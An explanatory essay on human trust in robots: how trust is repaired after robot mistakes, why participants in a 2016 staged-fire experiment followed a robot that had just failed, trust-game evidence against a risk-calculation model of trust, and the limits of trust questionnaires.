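Apologies and similar strategies do little on average to repair trust in a robot. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared a repair strategy with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". An earlier experiment by the same researchers, described by the World Economic Forum (2023), paired 240 people with a robot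 co-worker that made repeated mistakes. After three mistakes, apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore its trustworthiness.

Some individual experiments look more encouraging. In the study by Naderi and colleagues, participants regained 44% of their lost trust after the apology in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. But every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. Ratings of the robot's warmth also recovered much more than ratings of its competence, which suggests that people liked the robot again without fully believing that it would work. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake each repaired trust in a game.

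Compensation can reduce what a person loses when a robot fails without changing how often it fails. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which compensation was the most effective strategy for repairing trust in a robot that repeatedly violated it. A person who expects compensation can reasonably accept a higher failure rate than they would without it.

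Explanations can restore some trust even when they give people a reason to be more careful. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues had 44 students follow a virtual robot or human guide on simulated military missions. The guide was supposed to detect explosives. After a harmless explosion, average ratings of the guide's ability fell from 4.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale, then rose to 3.0 when the guide explained that its sensor had been too weak. When the guide instead explained that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger, its ability rating also recovered a little, but its benevolence rating fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7.

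Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the recovery the explanations caused. The response to the weak sensor is still odd, because the sensor was just as weak on the next stretch of the route. Some participants seem to have blamed only the guide's equipment, not the guide. That may be fair when judging a human soldier's skill, but someone walking behind the guide faces the same chance of an explosion whichever is at fault.

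Repairing trust can therefore create overtrust. Suppose a robot's true failure rate is 30%, and a failure leads a person to raise her estimate from 10% to 30%. A denial then persuades her to lower it to 10% again. If each failure causes a loss of 100, her estimated risk falls from 30 to 10 while the actual risk stays at 30. An experimenter who measured only trust would record this as a successful repair.

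## Why did people follow a robot that had just failed?

In the simulated emergency maze, one failure by the robot cut the share of people who followed it by 50 percentage points. Robinette and his colleagues then staged an emergency in a real building, and everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, whether or not it had just got lost. This result conflicts with the risk equation more than any other in the group's work, and researchers still disagree about how much of this behavior is overtrust.

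### The staged fire

Robinette, Wenchen Li and colleagues reported the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They recruited people at Georgia Tech, mostly of college age, and paid them $10. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told participants that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a comprehension test. They said the study was also testing how well the robot could guide people, but did not mention an emergency. An experimenter steered the robot by hand, and it carried an unlit sign that read "Emergency Guide Robot".

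The robot drove straight to the conference room for 13 of the 26 people in the main study and took a roundabout route for the other 13, circling in a nearby room on the way. While each participant sat reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. The participant opened the door to find smoke and the robot, its sign now lit and its arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. This was away from both the participant's route in and a nearby doorway marked with exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot.

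The researchers then ran small exploratory studies with worse failures. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list three conditions: a broken robot, an immobilized robot (5 people) and a robot that gave incorrect guidance during the emergency (6 people). There were 42 participants overall, so the broken robot condition must also have had 5. In some of these runs, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and a researcher told the participant that it had broken down. In the incorrect guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Gizmodo reported that two people squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit.

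| What the robot did | People | What they did in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the conference room | 13 | All followed |
| Took a roundabout route | 13 | All followed |
| Broke down or was immobilized | 10 | 9 or 10 followed |
| Pointed to a dark room during the emergency | 6 | 2 went in, 2 waited with the robot, 2 left |

In 2018, Wagner and colleagues combined these groups and reported that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not seen it fail. Fewer than half of the 29 came from the main study. These figures imply that at most 2 people left through the marked exit, but Robinette told R&D World that 3 did, while 37 followed the robot and 2 waited. Two people left in the dark-room group and nobody did in the main study, so the disagreement must concern one person in the groups whose robot broke down or was immobilized.

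### What the risk equation predicted

Wagner and colleagues had expected people to refuse the robot that got lost, because seeing its mistakes should make them think it more likely to fail and therefore riskier to follow. In the group's 2013 matrix for a fire, an evacuee's outcome is 0 if she follows a good robot, −5 if she searches alone and −20 if she follows a bad robot. The loss if the robot fails is therefore 20. Suppose she thinks the robot has a 10% chance of failing, then raises her estimate to 40% after watching it go round in circles. Her estimated risk, the probability of failure times the loss, rises from 2 to 8. If she cares only about the average outcome, she should tolerate a risk of up to 5, the benefit of following a good robot instead of searching alone. She should therefore follow the robot that went straight to the room and refuse the one that got lost.

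But these participants could leave the way they had walked in a few minutes earlier, without searching for an exit. If that route leaves a participant with −1 instead of −5, her tolerance falls to 1, and even a robot that fails 10% of the time is too risky. The behavior of the 13 people who followed the competent robot away from a route they knew is therefore puzzling too, unless they thought the fire had blocked it.

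The experiment shows that people will follow a robot that has just made mistakes, but it doesn't show that the mistakes had no effect. Everyone in both groups followed, so their behaviour couldn't reveal any difference in confidence, and 13 people is a small group. In a later online simulation, described in Wagner's (2021) *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, 75% of people followed a robot that offered to lead them to an exit, compared with 60% if it had made a mistake earlier. The mistake halved the number of followers per refusal, from 3 to 1.5. If 95% of people in a real corridor would follow a reliable robot, that is 19 followers per refusal, and halving it would still leave about 90% following. There would then be about a 27% chance that everyone in a group of 13 followed, so the staged fire could easily have missed an effect as strong as the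 one in the simulation.

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a smoke alarm surprised 112 people, and 95.28% followed the robot's guidance to a distant, less familiar exit. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) describes the procedure. A robot led each participant to a cubicle to read an article, and when the alarm sounded, the participant could follow the robot's directions or leave the way they had come. Some participants had one robot that led them all the way out, while others met a series of stationary robots, each pointing towards the next. In the online simulation, only 27% of people had followed stationary robots of this kind, even when the robots had made no mistakes.

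So people follow robots much more readily in a real corridor than on a screen, even when the robot hasn't failed earlier. The 2023 physical study confirms the high rate of following, but it did not repeat the 2016 comparison between a robot that had got lost and one that hadn't.

Other people can also draw evacuees away from a robot, and the participants in the staged fire had no crowd to follow. When participants in the online simulation saw a crowd running the other way, only 45% followed the robot that offered to lead them out, and fewer than 12% did if it had also made a mistake. As of 2021, Wagner knew of only one physical test by another group, and the robot in that test persuaded about 12% of the evacuees to follow it.

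### Six explanations

Researchers and commentators have proposed at least six reasons why people followed the robot, and only some of them would mean that people underestimated the risk.

| Why people may have followed | What it changes in the risk calculation | Is it overtrust? |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier mistake seemed irrelevant | Keeps the estimated failure probability low | Yes, if the mistake was a real warning |
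| The danger seemed unreal | Lowers the estimated loss | Not in a harmless experiment |
| The robot seemed to know more | Lowers the estimated failure probability and makes going alone look worse | Yes, if the estimated risk ends up too low |
| No other way out came to mind | Neither factor | No, because the person saw no choice |
| Stress narrowed their attention | Neither factor directly | Unclear |
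| They trusted the experimenters | Lowers the estimated loss or makes refusing costly | Not of the robot itself |

Most participants noticed the robot's mistake, but they may have thought it didn't predict how the robot would behave in a fire. Readers of security technologist Schneier's blog post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) argued that showing someone to a room and directing an evacuation are separate functions. The robot's sign encouraged this view because it presented emergencies as the robot's real job and lit up only when one began. The 2016 paper also reports that the only way to stop people from following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency.

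The simulations count against this explanation. People who watched a simulated robot take a roundabout route to a meeting room became much less willing to follow it when an emergency began, so they did connect the detour with the emergency. Timing may explain part of the difference. According to Wagner's slides, a simulated robot's apology or promise repaired trust better when it came as the person was choosing an exit than when it came just after the robot's mistake. People also see a lit sign and pointing arms as they choose an exit, and these may influence them more than the memory of a detour.

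Some participants said they had dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Others had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Scores on a questionnaire about realism were low. A participant who thinks the fire is fake is right to expect almost no loss. However, people followed the robot whether or not they said the emergency seemed realistic. The danger in the maze was plainly imaginary too, and many people there refused a robot that had failed. Disbelief explains why someone would see no harm in following the robot, but not why she would prefer an unfamiliar exit to the way she came in.

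Participants most often said they followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because nobody would program it to lead people astray. A person who believes this expects the robot to fail less often. She may also think the robot is pointing away from the marked exit because the fire is there. In the earlier example, the known route left her with −1. If she thinks that route leads into the fire and would leave her with −15, following the robot has a benefit of 15, so a robot with an estimated risk of 8 is worth following. If her only mistake is about the known route, she hasn't overtrusted the robot by the risk-based definition, because she hasn't underestimated the loss or the probability of failure.

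The evidence for this explanation comes from what people said after following the robot, when they may have been looking for a good reason for having done so. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, and Schneier asked whether people would trust it more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. Such a comparison would help show how much of the effect is specific to robots. Wagner has since recommended that evacuation robots act as authority figures, because good directions don't help if people ignore them, but that design would also make a robot with bad directions more dangerous.

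Few participants noticed the exit sign, and many concentrated almost entirely on the robot. If no other way out occurred to them, the situation did not meet the condition that a trustor has a choice. But they could also have retraced their route into the building, and Wagner's slides cite earlier research showing that evacuees tend to leave by the door they entered. It would be surprising if nearly all the participants forgot that door within minutes, though a robot pointing the other way might have kept them from thinking of it.

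Later experiments in virtual reality try to rule this explanation out. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022), the robot tells participants that they may use any exit and asks them to lead it out of a building. In the next building, it makes two obvious navigation errors. A fire then breaks out or a gunman arrives, and the robot guides participants away from clearly marked exits.

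In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe a simulated gunman attack that, unlike the staged fire, includes a comparison group who get no advice from the robot. For this group, the robot announces an emergency and powers down. For the other participants, it recommends hiding and later tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the gunman, although other people have visibly escaped through closer ones. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants take the simulated attack seriously and behave much as people did in earlier physical studies.

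This design makes it hard to argue that participants thought they had to follow the robot. It can't guarantee that they will think of an exit once the shooting starts, but the headset records where they look, so researchers can check whether those who follow the robot have seen one. Holbrook and colleagues measure overtrust by how much people follow the robot's advice, including its advice to hide. Including that advice is questionable because hiding from a gunman can be reasonable, while walking past open exits towards him is much more clearly a mistake.

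Stress could produce the same narrow focus on the robot. Wagner and colleagues cite research showing that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions, and they suggest that adrenaline might make people fix on the most obvious route. If so, participants never weighed the loss against the probability. The staged fire provides only weak evidence of stress. Participants' scores on a confusion scale changed noticeably, but confusion isn't the same as fear. Stress is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger seemed unreal, since someone who thinks the smoke is a trick has little reason to panic. Each explanation might be true of different participants. The virtual reality experiments can also help test the stress explanation, because they track grip strength and pupil size as signs of arousal.

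Finally, participants may have trusted the people who ran the experiment. The researchers had already told them to follow the robot once, and one of Schneier's readers suggested that it stood in for whoever gave that instruction. Robinette and colleagues wondered whether participants followed out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to finish the study. A participant could reasonably assume that a university would not let her burn, which lowers the estimated loss. She might also think that walking out would spoil the experiment, which makes refusing less attractive. This explanation fits the two people who waited by the robot at the dark room until the researchers fetched them, though confused people might do the same. The researchers did not test this explanation, which they could have done, for example, by having someone unconnected with the study introduce the robot.

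### Obedience outside the fire

A 2017 study by Serena Booth and colleagues avoids the problem of trust in the experimenters, because participants did not know they were taking part. A robot placed outside the locked door of a university dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. According to Wagner and colleagues, groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Students there had recently received security warnings. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

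The 13 may have judged the risk correctly, even though this looks like a striking case of overtrust. They had thought of a bomb, but they may have opened the door because they rightly judged that a robot with a box of food was very unlikely to contain one. It's also uncertain when they thought of the bomb, since a question about security might have suggested it. And the figures don't show that people were unusually trusting of a robot, because the same students might have held the door for a human stranger carrying a pizza.

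The trustor's own loss is also a poor measure of the danger in this case. A thief with a camera-equipped robot could rob any resident of the building, while the person who opens the door may lose nothing. She could estimate her own risk accurately and still expose her neighbours to a much larger one. Wagner and colleagues' risk equation would count the neighbours' losses only if she cares about them.

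The 2015 experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues is closer to the staged fire. Participants went along with a faulty domestic robot's odd requests despite their lower opinion of it. That lower opinion rules out the explanation that they missed the errors or thought them irrelevant to judging the robot. The requests differed from an evacuation, however, because some would damage someone else's property, and participants may have assumed that the experimenters had approved this.

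An experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues suggests why a real robot might be harder to refuse than a simulated one. Participants were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when it told them over video from another room. The robot on video could presumably have known as much about which books to throw away. Physical presence may increase obedience without changing people's estimates of the loss or the probability of failure.

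Poor communication on a screen is a less likely reason. Wagner reports that people understood a robot's directions about equally well whether they saw it in a simulation, on video or in person.

### When following is evidence of overtrust

After the staged fire, the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, and 81% indicated that following it meant they had trusted it. Wagner and colleagues doubt that this shows what people believed when they chose. They think participants inferred afterwards that they must have trusted the robot because they had followed it. The outcome can also affect the answer. All six people in the dark-room condition said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again, including the two who had gone into the room.

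The wording of the question also matters. In pilot studies for *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), some people took "disagree" to mean that they actively distrusted the robot. The researchers therefore added a third answer, "Trust was not involved in my decision", for people who neither trusted nor distrusted it. Someone who followed the robot out of politeness could choose that answer instead of reporting distrust.

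Refusing to follow a robot is just as ambiguous. Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging or Waiting?*, gave 20 people three minutes to leave a smoky simulated school with a robot's help. They could earn a bonus by collecting items on the way, but lost it all if they ran out of time. A participant who ignored the robot to pick up one more item might still have trusted its directions completely. Recording only where a person's route ends can also mislead researchers, because some people in Wagner's online simulation set off towards the robot's exit and then turned to follow the crowd.

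Following a robot is stronger evidence of overtrust when fewer people would follow it without overtrusting it. Suppose half the participants in an experiment underestimate the robot's risk, and all of them follow it. If 90% of the others also follow, because they are polite or don't believe the fire is real, then about 53% of those who follow underestimate the risk, barely more than the 50% of all participants who do. If only 20% of the others follow, the share rises to about 83%.

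Following the robot is therefore evidence of overtrust only if it is risky enough that people who judge the risk correctly would refuse. Participants must also know another way out, believe that the danger is real and feel free to ignore the robot.

The main 2016 study does not clearly meet any of these requirements. An experimenter was steering its robot, so the robot had no failure rate of its own, and in the emergency it pointed to a real exit. The 13 people who had watched it get lost ignored a warning. Some of them probably underestimated the chance that it would fail again, but we can't tell how many from their behaviour alone.

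The dark room is better evidence, because the robot was visibly pointing somewhere with no obvious way out. Two of six people went in, and two more stayed in the smoky building with the robot even though it wasn't helping them. With so few people, the share who would enter the room could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The two who entered may also have believed that the researchers would keep them safe.

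## Is trusting a robot really a calculation of risk?

The people who followed a robot through smoke in 2016 may never have calculated the risk. If the risk equation describes how people think, each of them multiplied a possible loss by its probability and compared the result with their tolerance for risk, θ.

Much of the evidence against this description comes from the trust game, a laboratory test of trust between strangers. In a common version, a player can keep $5 or hand it to a partner. If she hands it over, the experimenter raises it to $20, and the partner either returns $10 or keeps everything. She gains on average by trusting if the partner keeps everything less than half the time. The partner is a person, so the results may not apply to robots.

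### Tolerance for risk

The equation can't predict what anyone will do without a value for θ, and the maze and evacuation experiments did not measure one. If we infer θ from people's choices, the equation fits anything they do. Someone who follows a robot at an estimated risk of 30 must have a tolerance above 30, and someone who refuses at 2 must have a tolerance below 2. A real test would measure tolerance in one setting and use it to predict choices in another.

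*Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) reviews earlier trust-game studies in which people's general attitudes to risk did not predict whether they trusted a partner. In one of them, by Houser and colleagues, risk attitudes did predict how people bet when a computer decided how much to send back.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning point out that a person's general attitude to risk leaves out how risky a particular choice looks to her. A cautious person may still hand over her money if she thinks she has a 90% chance of getting it back. The researchers therefore set the odds themselves. In their main comparison, 75 students at Cornell University each decided whether to trust a partner with $5 and whether to bet $5 on a lottery with the same payoffs. The chance of receiving $10 in both decisions was 80% for 40 of the students and 46% for the other 35.

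| | 80% chance of $10 | 46% chance of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (loss × failure probability) | $2.00 | $5.40 |
| Bet on the lottery | 77.5% | 28.6% |
| Trusted the partner | 70.0% | 54.3% |

With a 46% chance, trusting returns $4.60 on average, less than the $5 a player could keep, yet most players trusted. Worse odds led many people to decline the lottery but had no statistically significant effect on trust. The study was too small to rule out an effect on trust, even one of more than 30 percentage points. But the odds had a significantly larger effect on lottery choices than on trust.

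Wagner and colleagues can answer this objection because they let θ depend on the type of risk. A person might tolerate more risk from a partner than from an urn of balls, in which case the lottery measures the wrong tolerance. But if people tolerated more risk from partners, more of them should have trusted at 80% as well, and slightly fewer did. The reply also makes the equation harder to use, because researchers would need to measure tolerance separately for evacuations, exoskeletons and cars.

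Houser and colleagues found that attitudes to risk did predict bets on a computer, which suggests that this problem may be smaller with machines. However, the computer's returns were arbitrary, so it was more like a lottery than a robot doing a job.

### Trusting out of obligation

In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue that people often trust because they feel they should. In one of their studies, players thought on average that a partner had a 45% chance of returning the money, but they wanted a 62% chance of winning before they would gamble the same sum. If each player had acted on their own two answers, only 30% would have trusted their partner, but 64% did.

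The way a choice is presented can matter more than its payoffs. Dunning and colleagues gave 121 students a trust game and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, in which both players chose at the same time. The students thought their partners about equally likely to cooperate in the two games, at 44% and 39%. Multiplying the chance that a partner wouldn't cooperate by the $10 loss gives estimated risks of $5.60 and $6.10. Yet 63% of students trusted their partner in the trust game, while 31% cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

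Players' feelings about refusing to trust explained more of their behaviour than their tolerance for risk did. Across several studies, 13% of the variation in who trusted was associated with how much more tense, anxious or guilty people would feel about withholding trust than giving it. Expectations of being repaid explained 9%, and risk tolerance 0.3%. Many players couldn't explain their choice. The most common reason given was "It's only $5", even from people who had refused to bet the same $5 on a lottery.

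Dunning and colleagues think players are reluctant to insult a partner by doubting her character. To test this, they made some partners decide by flipping a coin, so that refusing to trust no longer implied anything about the partner's character. The share of players who trusted fell from 67% to 44%, although the coin slightly improved the odds of being repaid.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic Trust*, argue that trusting others can't be a general social norm. People who always trusted would be easy to exploit, and if trust were a norm, bystanders would punish people who refused to trust, but they don't. This is a good argument against a duty to trust everyone, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that people dislike openly doubting the person they are dealing with.

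A robot has no character to insult, so a sense of obligation should influence people less when they decide whether to trust a robot than when they decide whether to trust a person. The risk equation might then describe trust in robots better than trust in people. The coin experiment supports this only indirectly, because replacing the partner with a coin removed her skill and effort as well as her character. A robot that looks for the exit and sometimes gets lost is between the two, since it has no character but its success still depends on skill.

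Designers also give some robots faces, voices and social manners. *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation* (Hannibal, 2022) argues that people respond to such robots as if they had intentions, even when they know the robots are machines. People may also follow a robot out of politeness to the researcher behind it, as some participants in the staged fire may have done.

### Choosing without probabilities

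A more basic objection, from Krueger and colleagues, is that trustors often have no probabilities to put into an equation. They use the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. A player who meets a stranger once, without being able to talk to him, has little basis for putting the chance that he will cheat her at 0.3 rather than 0.6, so she has to "replace probability with hope".

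People in this position can use heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. Krueger and colleagues list ten, several of which could apply to robots. A person may copy her friends or follow an expert. She may trust in order to learn, since she can't find out that her suspicions are wrong if she never trusts. She may also trust blindly because she sees no alternative, and afterwards describe this as a decision to trust. Wagner and colleagues suspected that something similar happened with the evacuees who said that following the robot meant they had trusted it.

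Other heuristics work poorly for robots. A trustor can guess what a stranger will do by imagining herself in his place, but this won't tell her whether a robot's cameras work in smoke.

People may also stick with the default. In an experiment that Krueger and colleagues describe, mentally tired players left more of the money where it started, so they trusted less than usual when the money started with them and more when it started with their partner. If this applies to machines, a tired driver might leave her car's automation on because it is already on, whatever she thinks of the risk.

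The equation can still be useful when the failure rate is uncertain, because a rough range may be enough. Suppose a person would lose 100 if a robot failed, and she accepts a risk of up to 20. After three flawless runs, failure rates of up to 63% are still plausible, so the risk could be above or below 20 and she can't use the equation to decide. After 100 flawless runs, the highest plausible rate is about 3%, so the risk is at most about 3 and she can follow the robot without knowing the exact figure.

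The objection is also weaker for robots than for strangers, because a manufacturer can test a robot thousands of times before anyone depends on it, whereas the stranger in a one-off game has no track record. The actual risk of following a robot may therefore be fairly well known, even if the person relying on it doesn't know how large that risk is.

### What people pay attention to

Even people who have the information they need may not use it. In *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, Anthony Evans and Joachim Krueger studied what trustors look at before they decide. For 33 of their 57 trustors, the payoffs were hidden in on-screen boxes that opened only while the cursor was over them.

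The partner's payoffs were worth checking because they showed how much he would gain by keeping the money. But trustors left at least one of the two boxes with these payoffs unopened 31% of the time. They left at least one of the three boxes with their own payoffs unopened only 15% of the time, although there were more of these to miss. As the partner's temptation to keep the money rose from game to game, the share of partners who returned it fell steeply (a correlation of −0.81), while the share of trustors who trusted fell much less consistently (−0.41).

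In a second experiment, 74 trustors also predicted how many partners would return the money in each game. They understood that temptation mattered but underestimated how much. When the index of temptation rose by 0.1, the share of partners who returned the money fell by about 9 percentage points, while the trustors' predictions fell by about 5. The trustors also didn't make full use of these predictions. Their choices responded more than twice as strongly to a change in their own payoffs as to a change in the predicted probability that had the same effect on their expected earnings. Evans and Krueger conclude that people trust too much when repayment is unlikely and too little when it is likely.

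*Elements of Trust*, by Krueger and Evans, reports an earlier pair of experiments in which the partner's temptation affected trust only when the trustor's own costs and benefits were favourable. Perhaps people check the stakes first and think about the partner only if the stakes look acceptable. But people who multiply loss by probability could produce the same pattern, because they would refuse sufficiently bad payoffs at any plausible probability.

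A robot gains nothing by misleading its user, so it has no temptation to do so that the user could overlook. A robot's performance is the best guide to how likely it is to fail, and people do seem to notice performance. Kalluri cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which, of all the factors studied, a robot's performance correlated most strongly with trust, at 0.60. The correlation was 0.22 for the trustor's personal characteristics and 0.17 for features of the task.

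The more worrying result for trust in robots is that people give too little weight to their own predictions. Suppose a person knows that a robot fails on 90% of its trips and that a failure would mean a loss of 100. She considers only the size of the loss and follows any robot whose failure would mean a loss of less than 120, so she follows this one. She correctly estimates the risk as 90% of 100, or 90, so she doesn't overtrust the robot under the risk-based definition. Telling her the true failure rate wouldn't help because she already knows it.

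### Rival models of trust and risk

Some researchers agree that risk matters to trust but disagree about its role. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, treat trust in an AI system as an attitude that a person weighs against perceived risk, which they define as what she expects to happen if she doesn't use the system. This is close to the value of finding her own way in the guide-robot example. She decides to rely on the system if it looks better than the alternative, and her trust is appropriate if the system really is better.

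*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) treats risk as a precondition of trust. A person can trust an AI system only if she thinks something bad could happen but might not. The paper calls her trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A researcher could test this by secretly making the system worse and checking whether her trust falls. If she trusts the system only because the screen looks professional, her trust won't fall, and her trust is unwarranted even if the system is excellent. The risk equation has no equivalent of this test, because it compares her estimate of the risk with the actual risk, regardless of how she formed the estimate.

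Xie and colleagues define trust as a hidden variable that summarises a person's past experience with a robot. Under this definition, a fire would affect a person's decision to follow the robot without necessarily changing how much they trust it.

Hannibal argues that research on trust in robots has neglected vulnerability, citing, among other examples, Wagner and colleagues' decision to replace it with risk. In her view, vulnerability arises in the encounter between a person and a robot and isn't a fixed property of either. She holds that people trust only if they voluntarily agree to be vulnerable. In one of her online studies, people imagined getting help from a robot while shopping for clothes. They felt vulnerable even in this ordinary situation, and the feeling correlated with their ratings of trust in the robot.

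These models can lead to very different conclusions about the same person. Suppose an evacuee follows the first guide robot through the smoke-filled building because she believes it cannot fail. The actual risk is 30, and following the robot is worth 70 on average, compared with 50 for finding her own way.

| Model | What it asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Risk equation | Is her estimated risk below the actual risk? | Yes, it is 0 instead of 30, so she overtrusts the robot |
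| Wisniewski and colleagues | Does she rely on the robot when it is the better option? | Yes, so her trust is appropriate |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Does she see a risk? | No, so she doesn't trust the robot at all |
| Hannibal | Does she agree to be vulnerable? | No, because she sees nothing to agree to, so this isn't trust |

This is partly a disagreement about the word "trust", but it has practical consequences. If trust requires people to see a risk, researchers would have to leave the most overconfident users out of their studies of trust, and those users may be in the most danger. A researcher who judged only the choice would find nothing wrong with this evacuee, although her belief could hurt her in a building that is easy to leave without help.

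The risk equation has the opposite flaw: it leaves out the alternative to relying on the system. In an example from Wisniewski and colleagues, a driver has allowed enough time to reach work on the interstate, but an outdated navigation system suggests local roads, which may be slower. She judges the system accurately but has little confidence in her own ability to find the way, so she takes its advice. Her trust is inappropriate because she would have done better on her usual route. Yet it doesn't count as overtrust under the equation, since she hasn't underestimated the risk of relying on the system. She has instead underestimated how well she would do without it.

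Hannibal's objection is strongest against the idea that trust is only about risk. If two people follow the same robot, one willingly and the other because her manager insists, they may face the same risk, but it would be odd to say that both trust it. Hannibal's definition is less useful for studying overtrust, because it doesn't let us calculate how far someone has underestimated a danger.

### A description and a standard

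The risk equation describes people's thinking poorly in trust games. It may do better with machines, but Wagner and colleagues reported in 2018 that some of their own experiments conflicted with their framework. The 2014 model by Robinette, Wagner and Howard aims only to predict whether people will accept a robot's help. It could do this well even if people follow robots out of politeness, provided that the surveys used to set its weights capture that effect. Accurate predictions therefore wouldn't show that anyone had calculated a risk.

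We can also use the equation as a standard for judging decisions, however people make them. A shopper who guesses the total of her bill can be wrong by $10 without having added anything up. Similarly, the risk of following the first guide robot is 30 whether someone does so out of politeness, out of habit or after multiplying carefully.

The trust game shows why using the equation as a description needs to be separated from using it as a standard. In the study where players expected 45% of partners to return the money, 79% did. The players' estimated risk was therefore $5.50 on average, while the actual risk was $2.10. The equation failed as a description because far more people trusted than their own estimates justified. As a standard, it shows that the players undertrusted their partners, but that those who handed over the money chose well, since they could expect $7.90 on average instead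 of $5.

We can include norms in the standard by counting them as part of the payoffs. At a 46% chance of repayment, trusting costs a player 40 cents on average, so trusting is reasonable if avoiding an insult to her partner is worth more than that to her. But we have to decide what politeness is worth before we look at what she did, because otherwise we could pick a value that justifies any choice. Politeness would also have to be worth far more than 40 cents to justify a visitor following a faulty robot through smoke to avoid seeming rude.

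Uncertainty is a problem for the equation both as a description of how people think and as a standard for judging their trust. If nobody has tested a robot in smoke, there is no reliable figure for the actual risk, so we can't say precisely how far someone has underestimated it. Testing the robot could help provide that figure, but no amount of testing would make people think in the way the equation describes.

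The risk-based definition of overtrust partly assumes that people estimate risk, because it compares the actual risk with a person's estimate. Someone who follows a robot because everyone else is following it may have no estimate, so the definition doesn't clearly apply to her. But if the actual risk is 30 and she would knowingly accept no more than 10, she shouldn't be following the robot, whether or not she estimated the risk.

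## Can the gap between estimated and actual risk be measured and reduced?

To measure overtrust under the risk-based definition, researchers need to know both the risk a person thinks she is taking and the risk she is actually taking in the same decision. Few studies have both. Experimenters often know how badly their robot performs because they arranged its failures. But they usually ask participants how much they trust the robot, which doesn't measure how likely participants think a loss is or how large they expect it to be.

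### What people believe

The overall score on one standard questionnaire, Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2016), can't be used as a person's estimate of the probability that a robot will fail. Respondents do estimate what percentage of the time the robot will be reliable or dependable, but the full scale has 40 items, and the list in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) also includes "friendly", "pleasant" and "supportive". Suppose a person expects a robot to be reliable 50% of the time and to be friendly, pleasant and supportive 90% of the time. Her average over these four items is 80%, but that doesn't mean she expects the robot to fail on 20% of trips. The scale also doesn't measure what she thinks would happen to her if it did fail.

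Trust questionnaires also differ in what they measure. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used Schaefer's scale alongside one for industrial robots, which has items such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". It describes Schaefer's scale as a considered judgement of performance and the industrial scale as a record of how the interaction felt. People complete both after the interaction, so the scales may miss changes from one moment to the next. An evacuee, for example, may not remember afterwards what she thought when she first saw the smoke.

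Some items on trust questionnaires don't make sense to the people answering them. *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) described the staged fire of 2016 to 78 people and asked them to rate the robot. Each person received one of four sets of items and could mark any item as not applicable. On average, people said that 34% of the items about sincerity and ethics could not apply to any robot. Nearly half said so about "principled". Nobody said this about items on Schaefer's scale, but people thought that 15% of those items did not apply to this robot. The answers changed for a description of a humanoid robot playing a game, so an item that works for one robot may not work for another. Leaving out the inapplicable items made little difference to overall trust scores, but a score can still be misleading if it includes ratings from people who thought the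 question was meaningless.

General questions also don't specify the circumstances. In *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, Holthausen argues for measuring trust in a particular driving situation, because different influences affect different types of trust. Such a scale could show whether a driver trusts her car less in snow than on a clear motorway, but not whether she thinks snow makes a crash more likely or more harmful.

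Questionnaires about risk come closer to what the equation needs. In her 2020 doctoral thesis, the psychologist Rachel Stuck developed and validated scales for perceived relational risk, which concerns the partner a person depends on, and perceived situational risk, which concerns the person's circumstances. In *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) recommend including risk in studies of trust in automation. *Measuring perceived risk in intelligent system interaction* presents a scale for three safety-critical fields and calls existing tools inadequate.

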